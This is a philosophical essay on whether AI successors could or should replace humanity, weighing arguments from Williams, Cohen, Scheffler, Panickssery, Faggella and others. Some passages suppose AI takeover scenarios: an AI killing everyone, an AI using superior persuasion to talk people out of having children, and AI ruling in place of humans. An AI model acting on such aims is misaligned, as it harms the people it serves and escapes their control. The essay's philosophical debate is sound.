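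Altshuler then makes a stronger claim, using Derek Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree. After I die, nobody will have my experiences, but some people will remember me and others will act on advice I gave them. Parfit found that thinking about death in this way made it seem less bad. If these connections are a weak form of survival, part of each of us can survive because other people continue to exist.

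This does not require the other people to be human. In his later paper, Altshuler says that if someone destroyed his body but gave many of his memories to a robot, that would be good enough to count as survival. An AI civilisation whose thoughts had developed from ours could therefore preserve us in Parfit's sense, provided it had experiences.

Altshuler considers animals rather than machines. He notes that saving the rhinoceros would be pointless if an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth, but might become more urgent if humans were about to die out and leave the rhinos behind. The rhinos would not remember us, and their lives would not reflect anything individual about ours, but he thinks their survival would be "the next best thing to an afterlife". He concludes that we should care about more than the human afterlife, and particularly about the species our survival threatens.

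One difficulty is that such survival may be too easy. In the later paper, Altshuler says that future people need not even remember him, as long as they care about some of the things he cares about. But a stranger in another country who loves the same music already does that, and few people would feel that they were surviving in her. Altshuler also grants that we may have other reasons to care about future people. A woman who plants an oak, for example, may simply want people she will never meet to have its shade. He also grants that if we saw future people mainly as a way to survive, they might do less to give our projects meaning.

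### Unfinished business

Bennett also thought that human history has been exciting and that some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete, so it would be "a shame if the story stopped soon". Bennett regarded this as a personal preference, but Knutzen tries to turn it into a reason that anyone could accept.

Knutzen distinguishes two ways in which a future activity can be valuable. Art has *perpetuation-value* because it is good for art to continue, though no goal would complete it. After visiting the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science has *progress-value* because it is good to get closer to its goal, the systematic understanding of nature. Scheffler's conservatism is mainly about keeping what we have, so it gives us no reason to prefer a culture that progresses to one that stands still. On Knutzen's view,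 extinction would be bad because it would prevent progress.

Knutzen thinks that discovering how common intelligent life is in the universe would make humanity's future more meaningful, even if the knowledge made nobody better off. Moral goals do not give us the same kind of reason to continue. We ought to make sure that everyone has enough to eat, but that is a reason to feed whoever exists, not a reason for there to be people.

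Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory although they do not live to see it. This comparison need not exclude non-human successors. A relay team does not win if a runner from another team carries its baton across the line, but that is because the rules of a race settle who belongs to the team, and science has no such rules. Historically, only a few privileged groups took part in science, and people from other groups joined by learning what their predecessors knew and adding to it. An AI could join in the same way and finish work that humans began.

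Whether the successors start from our work seems to be what matters. An AI that began with Newton and Einstein and went on to a unified theory would have completed something we started, whereas aliens in another galaxy who finished physics before human beings existed would not have.

Knutzen allows that there may be limits to what minds like ours can grasp. If there are, and an AI could go beyond them, the appeal to unfinished business would count in favour of a non-human successor. Someone who wanted only for science to be completed might even prefer machines that understood the universe in a thousand years to humans who never did. Bennett would not have shared that preference, because he also wanted the adventure to go on among his own kind.

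However, nature can't be understood without someone to understand it. Knutzen considers people who hold up lights in a pattern that would be beautiful from space, although nobody will ever see it from there. He agrees that this would be pointless, but thinks science is different because it pursues something of real value and people find meaning in it. An unconscious machine printing the final theory of physics on an empty planet would be much more like the lights.

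### Debts to earlier generations

Some philosophers believe that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and letting humanity end might seem to wrong nobody if everyone agreed to it. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that extinction would wrong our ancestors, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity.

The main example in Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* is a man called Jeff, who needs a new liver. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. He seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Their general principle is that if someone makes a great sacrifice she had no duty to make, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, that person wrongs her if he then fails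 to promote that good.

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. Kaczmarek and Beard say that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so we need not find the exact point at which we have done enough with it. Finneron-Burns also denies that we betray the trust of past people, since we never made an agreement with them. If you give your neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will start a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she does not think they have betrayed you. Kaczmarek and Beard think they have, though perhaps with a good enough excuse.

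Their answer to the neighbours case affects what we should say about non-human heirs. They hold that people who make sacrifices trust us to respond to moral reasons, not to fulfil their "wishes, dreams and hopes". A soldier may have died hoping that her grandchildren would live in freedom. But if her sacrifice instead enables a free AI civilisation to flourish, it may do just as much good, and on their view she has little to complain about. Similarly, if Jeff had been about to die in an accident and had left the liver to another patient, who lived for thirty years, Michael would hardly have felt that Jeff had wasted it.

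This works only for benefits that the heirs can receive. People who risked their lives to prevent a nuclear war helped save libraries and cities that an AI could inherit, but the benefit from those who worked to eradicate smallpox ends with the last human beings, because only humans could catch it.

Finneron-Burns also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume that bringing people into existence can benefit them. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that they assume this, but they mean only that existing can be good for someone, not that it is better for that person than never existing. If so, existing could also be good for a conscious AI. They add that they need not claim we have a duty to create anyone for that person's own sake, because the duty is to the people who made the sacrifices.

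That duty has limits. Nobody has to give up more for the sake of a past sacrifice than the benefactor gave up, and a decisive obligation should broadly fit people's long-term interests and their idea of a good life. So a couple who do not want children could have a good excuse for not having any, even if humanity were dying out. But they might have a weaker excuse for refusing to spend a few afternoons teaching the successors what the couple's own grandparents knew.

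Knutzen doubts that we have this kind of duty to the past. If we do, the successors would too, provided they could respond to moral reasons. They would have benefited from human sacrifices, including any that the last generation made for them, and they could wrong the dead by squandering what they inherited.

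## Williams on loyalty to one's own kind

An AI could finish a human mathematician's proof or make good use of what past people gave up for posterity, but it could not satisfy someone who wants human beings to continue because she is one. Bernard Williams defended this kind of attachment in a lecture he gave shortly before his death in 2003, later published as *The Human Prejudice*. The title refers to the charge that favouring human beings is a prejudice, which critics such as Peter Singer call *speciesism*, by analogy with racism and sexism.

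### No view from the cosmos

Renaissance writers disagreed about whether human beings were splendid or wretched, but nearly all of them thought that the universe, or God, took an interest in the answer. Williams finds a similar assumption in Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how small and brief human life is in a vast universe. Russell gives humanity a very low score, but there can be no score at all without a test. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.)

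Williams thinks there is no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, human beings are neither important nor unimportant from it. They are important from our own point of view, which is the only one available unless we meet other creatures whose opinion of us we could respect. So a person who puts human beings first need only claim that they matter more to us than other creatures do, not that they matter more absolutely.

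Williams uses the same idea against Singer, who thinks that killing a human being is usually worse than killing an animal because of properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these properties should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, we also value human beings. If they count because the world is better for containing these properties, that answer again relies on the cosmic point of view.

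Singer can escape this dilemma. As Thomas Nagel explains in a review for The New York Review of Books, Singer borrows the phrase "the point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for the human capacity to care equally about all sentient beings. Ned Hettinger makes a related objection in his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. If people can judge from a human point of view that human beings matter more, they can also judge from that point of view that human beings do not matter more. Williams has shown that loyalty to humanity needs no support from the cosmos, but the same is true of criticism of that loyalty.

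Williams also argues more directly against impartial concern. Utilitarians often try to correct our biases by imagining an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. Williams replies that feeling all that suffering for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would annihilate the planet. Singer and Julian Savulescu both object that the observer would feel the world's happiness too. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes their replies and defends Williams, suggesting that the happiness would be little consolation to anyone who felt the suffering. Even if so, Singer could give up the observer and keep the principle that equal suffering counts equally, just as a judge can give two claimants equal weight without feeling what either of them feels.

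### A reason with nothing behind it

Williams points out that when we hear there are human beings in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking whether they are intelligent or self-aware. Hettinger objects that we would do less for someone in a permanent vegetative state, so an individual's properties do matter. The example shows that being human is not the only thing that matters, but it could still matter.

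According to Williams, racists have seldom treated race as a reason in this way. Some discriminated without justifying it. Others, when they had to justify themselves, made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they were mistreating. By contrast, we openly say we believe in human rights, and we don't seem to rely on a further claim about what makes human beings special. It is hard to see what distinctive features such as language, literature and technology have to do with our willingness to eat other animals but not one another. People who spray insecticide don't have to think human beings are more marvellous than insects, whose variety is among the most spectacular results of evolution.

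So a justification can stop at "it's a human being". Hettinger asks why this partiality should need no justification, since it departs from equal treatment. Williams could answer that every justification has to stop somewhere. Hettinger himself treats the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics. But people have also had bad starting points, and someone who has run out of reasons may just be prejudiced.

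### The visitors

Williams says that the only moral question about our relations with other animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot ask for a justification or understand one. He then imagines that intelligent creatures who could do both arrive from space, and asks what loyalty to humanity would involve in that case.

If aliens came to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, we would defend ourselves. Williams describes two harder cases. In one, the visitors are kind but disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live with us, "rather closely". They may also want to make the rest of the world more disgusting by our standards. In the other, the visitors are fairly good-looking, benevolent and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict,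 so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

Human beings would probably divide into collaborators and resisters. Williams compares the resisters, whose slogan might be "Defend humanity", to a people such as the Basques defending its identity against a group that wants to absorb it. They act out of loyalty to their species or identification with it. He thinks we already act on this loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We never have to state it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

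The collaborators appeal to principles they share with the visitors. Under those principles, it might be enough for the two sides to leave each other alone. But if they have to live together, the principles might not protect human peculiarities, in which case the collaborators would be right to let the visitors remove them. Williams then supposes that the visitors, who are wise and fair-minded, conclude that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never be better until we are gone. He does not say the collaborators would have to agree. But if they hesitated, he doesn't see how they could be sure their hesitation was not one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

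The question is meant to show that if we insist every human attachment needs approval from some higher authority, we could lose any ground for objecting to our own removal. Williams thinks this insistence leads either to self-deception or to a hatred of humanity.

Singer is willing to accept the conclusion, replying in a passage Grau quotes, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find our removal necessary, but he says that if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should not let a "tribal" instinct prevent it. Grau doubts that argument will ever settle this, because Singer and Williams disagree about how far a moral theory may override our ordinary attachments.

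However, people who object to the removal need not choose between loyalty and Singer's utilitarianism. They could hold that it is wrong to kill innocent people even to make the universe better. This principle would protect humans and visitors from each other without favouring either species. But it protects individual persons rather than humanity itself. If the visitors persuaded everyone to agree freely to stop having children, humanity would end without anyone violating the principle, though the resisters could still appeal to loyalty.

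### A reason for members only

Unlike Cohen's particular value, loyalty to humanity gives a reason only to human beings. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, illustrates this with Martians. If membership of the human species is a special relation, it may give us a reason to treat a human being with severe cognitive impairments better than an animal with the same capacities, but it would give Martians no such reason. Martians might still have an indirect reason, as we have a reason to be careful with other people's pets. Similarly, an AI civilisation could respect our loyalty to humanity without sharing it.

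McMahan considers one way to extend the reason to Martians. Some philosophers argue that every human being, however impaired, has a high moral status because human beings are rational by nature. He replies with an analogy to original sin. Suppose all human beings are born sinful and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but God has made one woman without sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. Surely a just God would not condemn her because sinfulness is typical of her kind. If a trait typical of a kind can't count against a member who lacks it, it is hard to see why it should count in such a member's favour.

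Loyalty can also give different groups conflicting reasons, because it binds only their own members. If we may be loyal to our kind, the visitors may be loyal to theirs, and so may an AI civilisation. Williams is not troubled by this. He says that if the visitors wanted to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and he quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who thought that a tiger attacking him was in the right and that he was also in the right to strike it down. Loyalty can therefore give each side reasons to act without giving an onlooker a basis for deciding who should win.

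Loyalty also does not require humanity to be especially valuable. Williams thought there were "many things to loathe about human beings". A woman might admit that her neighbour's brother is kinder and cleverer than her own and still take her own brother's side. Similarly, someone could think an AI civilisation better than humanity and remain loyal to humanity. Cohen thinks a large enough gain in value can justify replacing something valuable. Loyalty, by contrast, does not obviously weaken as the rival improves, though it may not be very strong to begin with. Williams does not say how strong it is, and Grau expressly leaves open when being human should count and how much.

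Williams's view is closer to Cohen's idea of personal value and his remark that human beings "are us". But Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) point out in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* that personal value depends on something further, such as a shared history, whereas Williams treats being human as a reason that needs no such support.

Family loyalty usually has that support too. If two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, most people think you may save your brother. You have shared a life with him, but you will never meet most human beings. Pugh and colleagues note that loyalty to a nation raises the same problem, since nobody knows all their compatriots. Anyone who thinks we may favour compatriots we have never met accepts that loyalty does not require acquaintance.

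### People who feel no loyalty

Grau also discusses Savulescu's objection that the argument relies on Williams's theory of reasons. On that theory, a person has a reason to do something only if she could conclude that she should do it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates her. Savulescu complains that parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to care about them.

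Grau replies that Williams counts loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as motivation, as well as present desires. Deliberation can also involve imagination. An indifferent father who imagined his daughter's life in detail might well come to care about her, and if so, he had a reason to care all along. Grau adds that the case for loyalty could hold without Williams's theory. If some reasons do not depend on our motivation, one of them might be a reason for human beings to care about humanity.

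This answers Savulescu, but Williams has little to say to someone who has thought carefully and still feels no loyalty to humanity. A successionist asked "Which side are you on?" could sincerely name the other side. Grau concedes that Williams has no real argument against a person who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such. Williams could only point out that her values have no firmer foundation than his.

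### How far the comparison with racism goes

McMahan places special relations on a scale. Almost everyone thinks being someone's parent matters morally, and almost nobody thinks belonging to the same animal kingdom does. Belonging to the same race is worse than irrelevant, because loyalty based on it does harm. McMahan puts species close to race, since both are purely biological relations. He allows that species loyalty may make us kinder to people with severe cognitive impairments, but he thinks the animals it harms far outnumber the people it helps.

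The comparison with racism succeeds against one of Williams's arguments. Savulescu observes that a racist could give up false theories about intelligence and treat race as a basic reason. If a man said calmly that "he's white" needed no further justification, his reasoning would have the same structure as Williams's, but it would be no less odious for that. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference in structure does not prove him innocent of prejudice. Grau's reading is fair, but it means that loyalty to humanity needs a different defence.

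Williams also argues that a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because the people he is talking about, unlike animals, can speak for themselves. This contrast gives meat-eaters a good reply, but it would not help against an AI that could ask why its interests counted for less, since such an AI would be more like an oppressed human group than like an animal.

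The comparison is weaker when loyalty is only a wish for one's own kind to continue. A Basque can work to keep her language alive without thinking that the interests of people in Madrid count for less. A man who wants his *race* to continue as a separate group usually alarms us, and rightly, because races blend when people have children together, and his wish can come true only if somebody keeps them apart. Human beings and Williams's visitors could not blend in this way, as he notes, so someone can want humanity to continue without wanting to keep any couple apart.

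It may also matter which group is stronger. Williams remarks that many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and distrust it in dominant ones, though he doesn't try to explain why. The likely reason is that weak groups use loyalty to protect themselves, whereas strong ones use it to shut others out. If so, loyalty to humanity would be easier to defend when a more powerful civilisation was displacing us than when AI systems were at our mercy.

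Pugh and colleagues argue that partiality is justified only towards valuable attachments, since otherwise it would be equally acceptable to save a drowning man because of his race. Williams would not have wanted to give this further justification. But without it, he can't explain why his starting point is better than the racist's, and human fellowship is plausibly valuable.

### Whom the loyalty covers

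Savulescu calls species membership arbitrary, because it is only a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. Grau, following the philosophers Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita, answers that Williams means the everyday concept of a human being rather than the biologist's. The everyday concept is much older than genetics and includes our ways of treating one another. Diamond's example is that we do not eat our dead, although a corpse has no thoughts or feelings. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and according to Grau she too doubts that the concept is simply biological.

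Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not mind much, and from this he infers that species does not matter to us. Grau infers instead that we would go on thinking of everyone as human. Grau's interpretation seems better, since the silicon people are our neighbours and colleagues, who have grown up and buried their parents alongside us.

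But if sharing a life with us is enough to make silicon people human, it might be enough for some AI systems too. Loyalty to humanity would then give no reason to keep them from taking our place. An AI civilisation that had only read about human life would have a much weaker claim to being human. The everyday concept has no precise boundary, so people who are equally loyal to humanity could disagree about whether a particular successor was part of it.

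The concept also makes it harder for McMahan to treat species as a purely biological relation, like race. He could reply that people with the most severe cognitive impairments do not share our values or take much part in our common life. But others still name them, look after them and mourn them when they die, so their relation to the rest of us is not purely biological.

Williams denies that loyalty to human beings has to cover embryos. He recalls Jonathan Glover's remark that a man promised a chicken dinner could complain if he got an omelette made of fertilised eggs. Similarly, a human embryo is human, but it doesn't follow that it is a human being. People not yet conceived are even further from belonging to the group.

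### The living and the species

Williams speaks of loyalty to the species, but a rescue from a burning building shows only that we care about people who already exist, not whether we want there to be human beings in a thousand years. The comparison with the Basques is relevant to that question, because someone who defends a people's identity usually wants it to outlast her.

Someone could therefore feel strong loyalty to everyone now alive and much less to the species as a whole, including all its possible descendants. This could be a reason to develop AI faster. Many old and sick people will die if medicine advances only at its present pace, and AI might save some of them by speeding up that progress, though we would have to weigh this against the dangers of AI. Such a person might add that once we extend our loyalty to beings who do not exist yet, there is no clear reason to include only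 human ones. Future AI systems would probably be far more powerful than our biological descendants, and so more useful allies.

The appeal to power is a poor argument about loyalty. Williams says that joining the visitors because we could not beat them "might be sensible if not very heroic". It would be prudent, but a loyal person sometimes stays with the weaker side. The rest of the argument is serious, though. A man can love his parents and sisters without caring whether the family line continues, and nothing in Williams's essay shows that this is a mistake.

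Suppose we had to choose between two policies. Under the first, AI arrives soon and gives everyone now alive another fifty healthy years, but people gradually stop having children and AI systems take over from them. Under the second, AI arrives slowly, people die at the usual ages and human generations continue. Loyalty to the living favours the first policy, and loyalty to the species favours the second. Many people would choose the second if the first offered only a few extra months of life, but loyalty to the species would have to be very strong to outweigh fifty years for billions of people.

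The two loyalties overlap, because living people care about what happens after they die. If most of them would hate to belong to the last generation, anyone loyal to them has a reason to want another generation to follow. But if they were content for humanity to end, as in the gentle extinction, loyalty to them would give no reason to object, though loyalty to the species still would.

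## Whether an AI of equal value could take humanity's place

An appeal to loyalty is least likely to persuade the people who already hope AI will replace us. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy.

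### The case for a worthy successor

The idea predates the symposium, and the commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces it to books and articles by the AI researchers Hans Moravec (1988) and Marvin Minsky (1994).

Faggella starts from the idea that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine.

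We don't mind losing a torch once another carries the flame, so comparing humanity to a torch treats it as only a carrier of consciousness. This assumes what Cohen denied, that a valuable thing matters only for the value it carries. Someone can think that consciousness is what makes us precious and still want to keep us, as Cohen wanted to keep the Tintoretto. AI could also carry consciousness alongside us, so even if it could take consciousness to other galaxies, we would need a further reason to let humanity end.

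Other supporters appeal to the direction of history. At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, whose recollection appears in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the effective accelerationism movement, speaks of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. But a change can be natural without being desirable, as the Sun's expansion into a red giant will be.

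### Preferring our own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value under which only biological humans count. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

Panickssery says that biology has hardwired this preference in her. One reader replied that biology had also given them a preference for hurting people who oppose them, and that they work hard to suppress it. The reader is right that a preference's origin does not justify it. But most people who think carefully about their love for their family still endorse it, while few would endorse a wish to hurt their opponents. The same reader thought we might create beings who deserved more love than humans do, and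 would want to meet them before accepting them as successors. Someone who came to love such beings would still love humanity too, and would have no reason to give up either.

Panickssery accepts some kinds of succession. She has no complaint about our evolution from apes, which she contrasts with an imagined history in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks gradual change is acceptable if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, but the llamas replace the chimps without descending from them.

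The two histories differ in more than descent, because nobody asked the chimps whether they wanted to be sterilised. If the chimps had stopped breeding by choice, the llamas' success would be less objectionable, and any remaining regret would be about the end of the chimps' line. Panickssery does seem to be attached to a line of descent rather than to biological bodies. She says it might be fine if an accurate computer simulation ran her family's future evolution at enormous speed, provided that everyone in it lived a full life.

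The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* describes a lecture by Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who defended what he called "human chauvinism". Ball argued that humans should stay in control of the world because they built its societies and civilisation. This resembles a founder's claim, in that a family that built a farm may keep it even if strangers would run it equally well. A rival's equal value would not defeat such a claim. But the claim does not oblige anyone to have children, and if the last of the family chose to leave the farm to the strangers, nobody could complain on the family's behalf.

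The post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* describes an imaginary engineered forest where the trees grow handholds and peaches, nothing bites, and the wolves never attack people. The writer would love such a forest but would not want it to replace all the others. Most of us would probably agree, though partly because we like variety. That is a reason to have both kinds of forest, and if only engineered forests were left, it would be a reason to plant a wild one. Similarly, a love of variety supports having both humanity and AI, and does not favour humanity in particular.

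### Three grades of equivalence

A value-equivalent AI could match humanity more or less closely.

- An *equal* has as much value as humanity, but perhaps of quite different kinds. It might be a vast, contented civilisation with no art and no friendship.
- A *counterpart* has the same kinds of value as humanity, in the same amounts, and the same ideals. It makes music, does science and tries to be just, but it learned none of this from us.
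- An *heir* is a counterpart that also comes from us. We made it and taught it, and it carries on our traditions and regards our history as its own.

The blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* helps show how an AI might be humanity's equal without being its counterpart. It treats AIs as more acceptable successors if they are distinct individuals and have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI with almost any goal would have some of these. Even one that wanted only to make paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines, but it might have no use for music. And if millions of copies of one program formed a hive mind, there could be great happiness but no friendships.

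The table gives a verdict on whether each successor could take humanity's place. "No" means the ground in question still gives someone a reason to keep humanity rather than replace it, although other reasons might outweigh it. Scheffler has two rows because his argument about our activities and his appeal to love lead to different verdicts.

| Ground | An equal | A counterpart | An heir |
|---|---|---|---|
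| Cohen: keeping existing valuable things | No. It is a different thing, and humanity would be lost. | No. Having all of humanity's good qualities does not make it humanity. | No, if humanity ends with the last human being. If AI can join humanity, nothing has been replaced. |
| Frick: sustaining humanity for its final value | No. It may lack the reasoning, morality and art for which he values humanity. | Undecided. Yes if he values any life with those capacities, no if he values human life. | Undecided for the same reason, but closer to yes, because it keeps our shared memory. |
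| Scheffler: our activities depend on successors | No. It need not care about anything we do. | Partly. It would value science and music but would not take up our work. | Mostly yes. It could finish our theorems, but our cancer research would not help it. |
| Scheffler: love of humanity | No. People love humanity, not an amount of value. | No. The double of someone you love is someone else. | Undecided. Some people might love it as family, while others would still mourn human beings. |
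| Williams: loyalty to one's own kind | No. Its value does not make it one of us. | No. It could share our ideals and still be a stranger. | Undecided. No if it knows human life only from books, perhaps yes if it has long shared that life. |

Each of these grounds is a reason to reject a successor that is merely equal in value to humanity, while someone who cares only about total value would accept all three successors. This is awkward for Faggella, who recommends his successor partly because it would have kinds of value we can't imagine. On these grounds, that strangeness counts against it because it makes the successor less like a counterpart to humanity.

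An AI could take humanity's place in two ways. On Scheffler's argument about our activities, it could do so even if humanity ended, as long as it went on doing what we needed future people to do. On Cohen's and Williams's views, it could do so only by becoming part of humanity, so that humanity had not ended. An AI might learn enough mathematics in a few years to finish our theorems, but becoming one of us would probably take generations of shared life.

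### Equal, better and much better

On Cohen's view, even a slight preference for keeping what exists is enough to reject replacing humanity with an AI of exactly equal value, because the replacement would add no value. Someone who wants to defend humanity only against such an AI therefore doesn't need to say how strong the preference should be, and Cohen declined to say. But nobody could measure the value of a civilisation exactly, so if the preference were very weak, a small error in the estimate could reverse the decision.

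If the AI is more valuable than humanity, the size of the premium matters. Suppose humanity's future is worth 1,000 and the premium is fixed at 50. A conservative then refuses an AI worth 1,040 but accepts one worth 1,060. Faggella expects a successor closer to one worth 100,000, and a premium of 50 would hardly matter in that case.

Now suppose that the premium grows with the gain. Let *g* be the gain in value, and let the premium be 50 + 0.6*g*. The replacement should go ahead only if

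*g* > 50 + 0.6*g*,

which means that *g* must be more than 125. The conservative now refuses the AI worth 1,060, because the premium has risen to 86. An AI worth 1,200 would still win, with a gain of 200 against a premium of 170. If the premium were 50 + 0.99*g*, the gain would have to be more than 5,000, so the conservative would refuse an AI almost six times as valuable as humanity. To refuse every possible successor, the premium must grow at least as fast as the gain.

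A premium of 50 + 0.6*g* seems odd because it gives humanity more protection the better its rival is. But it gives exactly the same verdicts as a fixed premium of 50 and a rule that counts only 40 per cent of the gain. One possible reason for such a rule is that the gain goes to beings who would otherwise never exist. If existing is never better for someone than never existing, as Nebel's premise holds, none of the gain to them would count. The rule would discount the happiness of future human beings in the same way, so it does not favour our species.

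Someone who rejects the discount will find it harder to explain why no successor could be good enough. Panickssery says she would prefer our actual descendants to spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and with less total value, but she does not say how much less value she would accept.

### How the replacement comes about

If an AI killed everyone, most of the wrong would be to the people it killed. A Wall Street Journal writer asked the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes his reply that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". People have a claim not to be killed whether or not their DNA is sacred, and a conscious AI would have the same claim against us.

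Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. They would condemn an AI that killed everyone, but would not object to one that gave everyone sound reasons not to have children. A few others would welcome an end to humanity because human life contains so much suffering. They have no reason to prefer a successor that would suffer as much as humans do.

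The gentle extinction requires a free choice, and people can lack one even if nobody is killed. An AI that was much better than us at persuasion might use bad arguments to talk people out of having children. A reader of Panickssery's post imagined that most people might come to regard having an unenhanced child as child abuse. If they banned it, nobody would die early, but parents who wanted such children would not have chosen the result.

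It is unclear how many people would freely choose replacement. Vox's reporter thinks the average person would probably find the symposium's ideas repugnant, but this is an impression, not a poll result. One of Panickssery's readers guessed that no outcome would please more than half the population, while another thought that most people clearly do not want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. Even if a large majority voted for replacement, it would not be a free choice for those who voted against it and wanted children.

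AI could live alongside humanity. Nothing in Cohen, Frick, Scheffler or Williams counts against this, provided that humanity continues to do well. Someone who wants as much value as possible should also prefer both to AI alone, unless humans use resources that AI could use better. Panickssery's readers discussed dividing the universe so that people who want ordinary human lives would get everything within a billion light years, and impartial transhumanists would get the rest. If we could reach only about 10 billion light years, as one reader thought, the human share would be about a thousandth of the reachable volume, ignoring the expansion of space. Even that thousandth might hold far more value than our species could.

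Another reader objected that dividing up space does not settle disagreements about what anyone may do in it. Filling one part of the universe with vegans does not make up for filling another with factory farms. Dividing up space also does not settle disagreements about power over a shared world. Wisdom of Crowds' *Humanity Matters* describes an argument by Tom Davidson that, if AI leads to great concentrations of power, rule by AI might be better than rule by humans, who evolved to be selfish. Even if Davidson is right, his argument supports letting AI govern people, not replace them.

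### An heir in case humanity ends anyway

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose artificial successors as insurance against human extinction. They think we should try to prevent extinction, but that a ruined climate or a series of incurable viruses might one day make it unavoidable. If it came slowly enough, we could prepare humanoid robots to preserve some of what is valuable about us.

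Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a sick girl, Josie, wants a robot called Klara to learn her daughter's ways so that it can take Josie's place if she dies. Similarly, a successor could have a particular person's character, habits and memories, with the memories in the form of stories, images, sounds and smells, though other successors would not be copies of anyone.

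Since we probably couldn't build billions of sophisticated robots, someone would have to decide whom to copy. We might choose the young, or prefer novelists and old people because they have more experience to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt a vote could settle the question. They suggest people could instead vote to leave the decision to a machine-learning system, which experts would train to select the traits that would best help the successors flourish.

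The robots that replaced us would probably not be conscious, so Lavazza and Vilaça accept that only part of humanity's value would survive. But the robots might act well towards one another, as Klara does when she gives up a component for Josie's sake. They might even restart life from chemicals and speed up its evolution towards beings like us.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a reply to Lavazza and Vilaça, questions whether unconscious successors would be worth much. Few of us would want extra years of life as sleepwalkers, unaware of anything we did, even if we became superb pianists. This is convincing about the successors themselves, but it does not apply to any conscious life they might restart. A seed bank isn't conscious either, but it could be very valuable after a catastrophe.

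The reply also suggests that the money might be better spent on preventing extinction, though it grants that ignoring the worst case could be irresponsible. To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose that humanity's future is worth 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of being lost. Preparing successors worth 20 would add 2 on average. If the same money could reduce the risk to 7 per cent, that would add 3, so prevention would be better. If the successors were worth 40, preparing them would add 4 and would be the better option. Any premium for humanity itself would count in favour of prevention.

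In the special case of rogue AI, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of artificial successors might be able to stop it. According to the reply, a network that could do this should also have been able to save humanity.

The prospects are better if the successors are conscious and have the memories and character of particular people. On some theories of personal identity, those people would survive. The reply calls this a "benign" extinction, because the species would disappear while its members lived on. Cohen could still regret the loss of humanity, even if nobody had died.

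The arguments for keeping humanity don't count against building an heir of this kind, because building one doesn't require giving humanity up. Panickssery agrees that a worthy AI successor would be worth trying to build if extinction were nearly inevitable. But a comforting plan for what comes after extinction might make people try less hard to survive.

Lavazza and Vilaça hope the heir would preserve a society like ours, without most of its present flaws. Cohen wanted to keep some of our bad features, so he would have thought something was missing. Similarly, a mother in Josie's mother's position would presumably want her own daughter back, faults included.

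### Whether AI is already one of us

Some people think AI could not replace humanity because it already belongs to humanity. A researcher at a major AI company told Vox that humans don't need to survive, because AI has learned from human text, so the human spirit will live on. But an abandoned library is also full of human text, and nobody would say humanity had survived in it. For humanity to survive in an AI, the AI would have to carry on human life or culture in some way, not merely contain a record of it.

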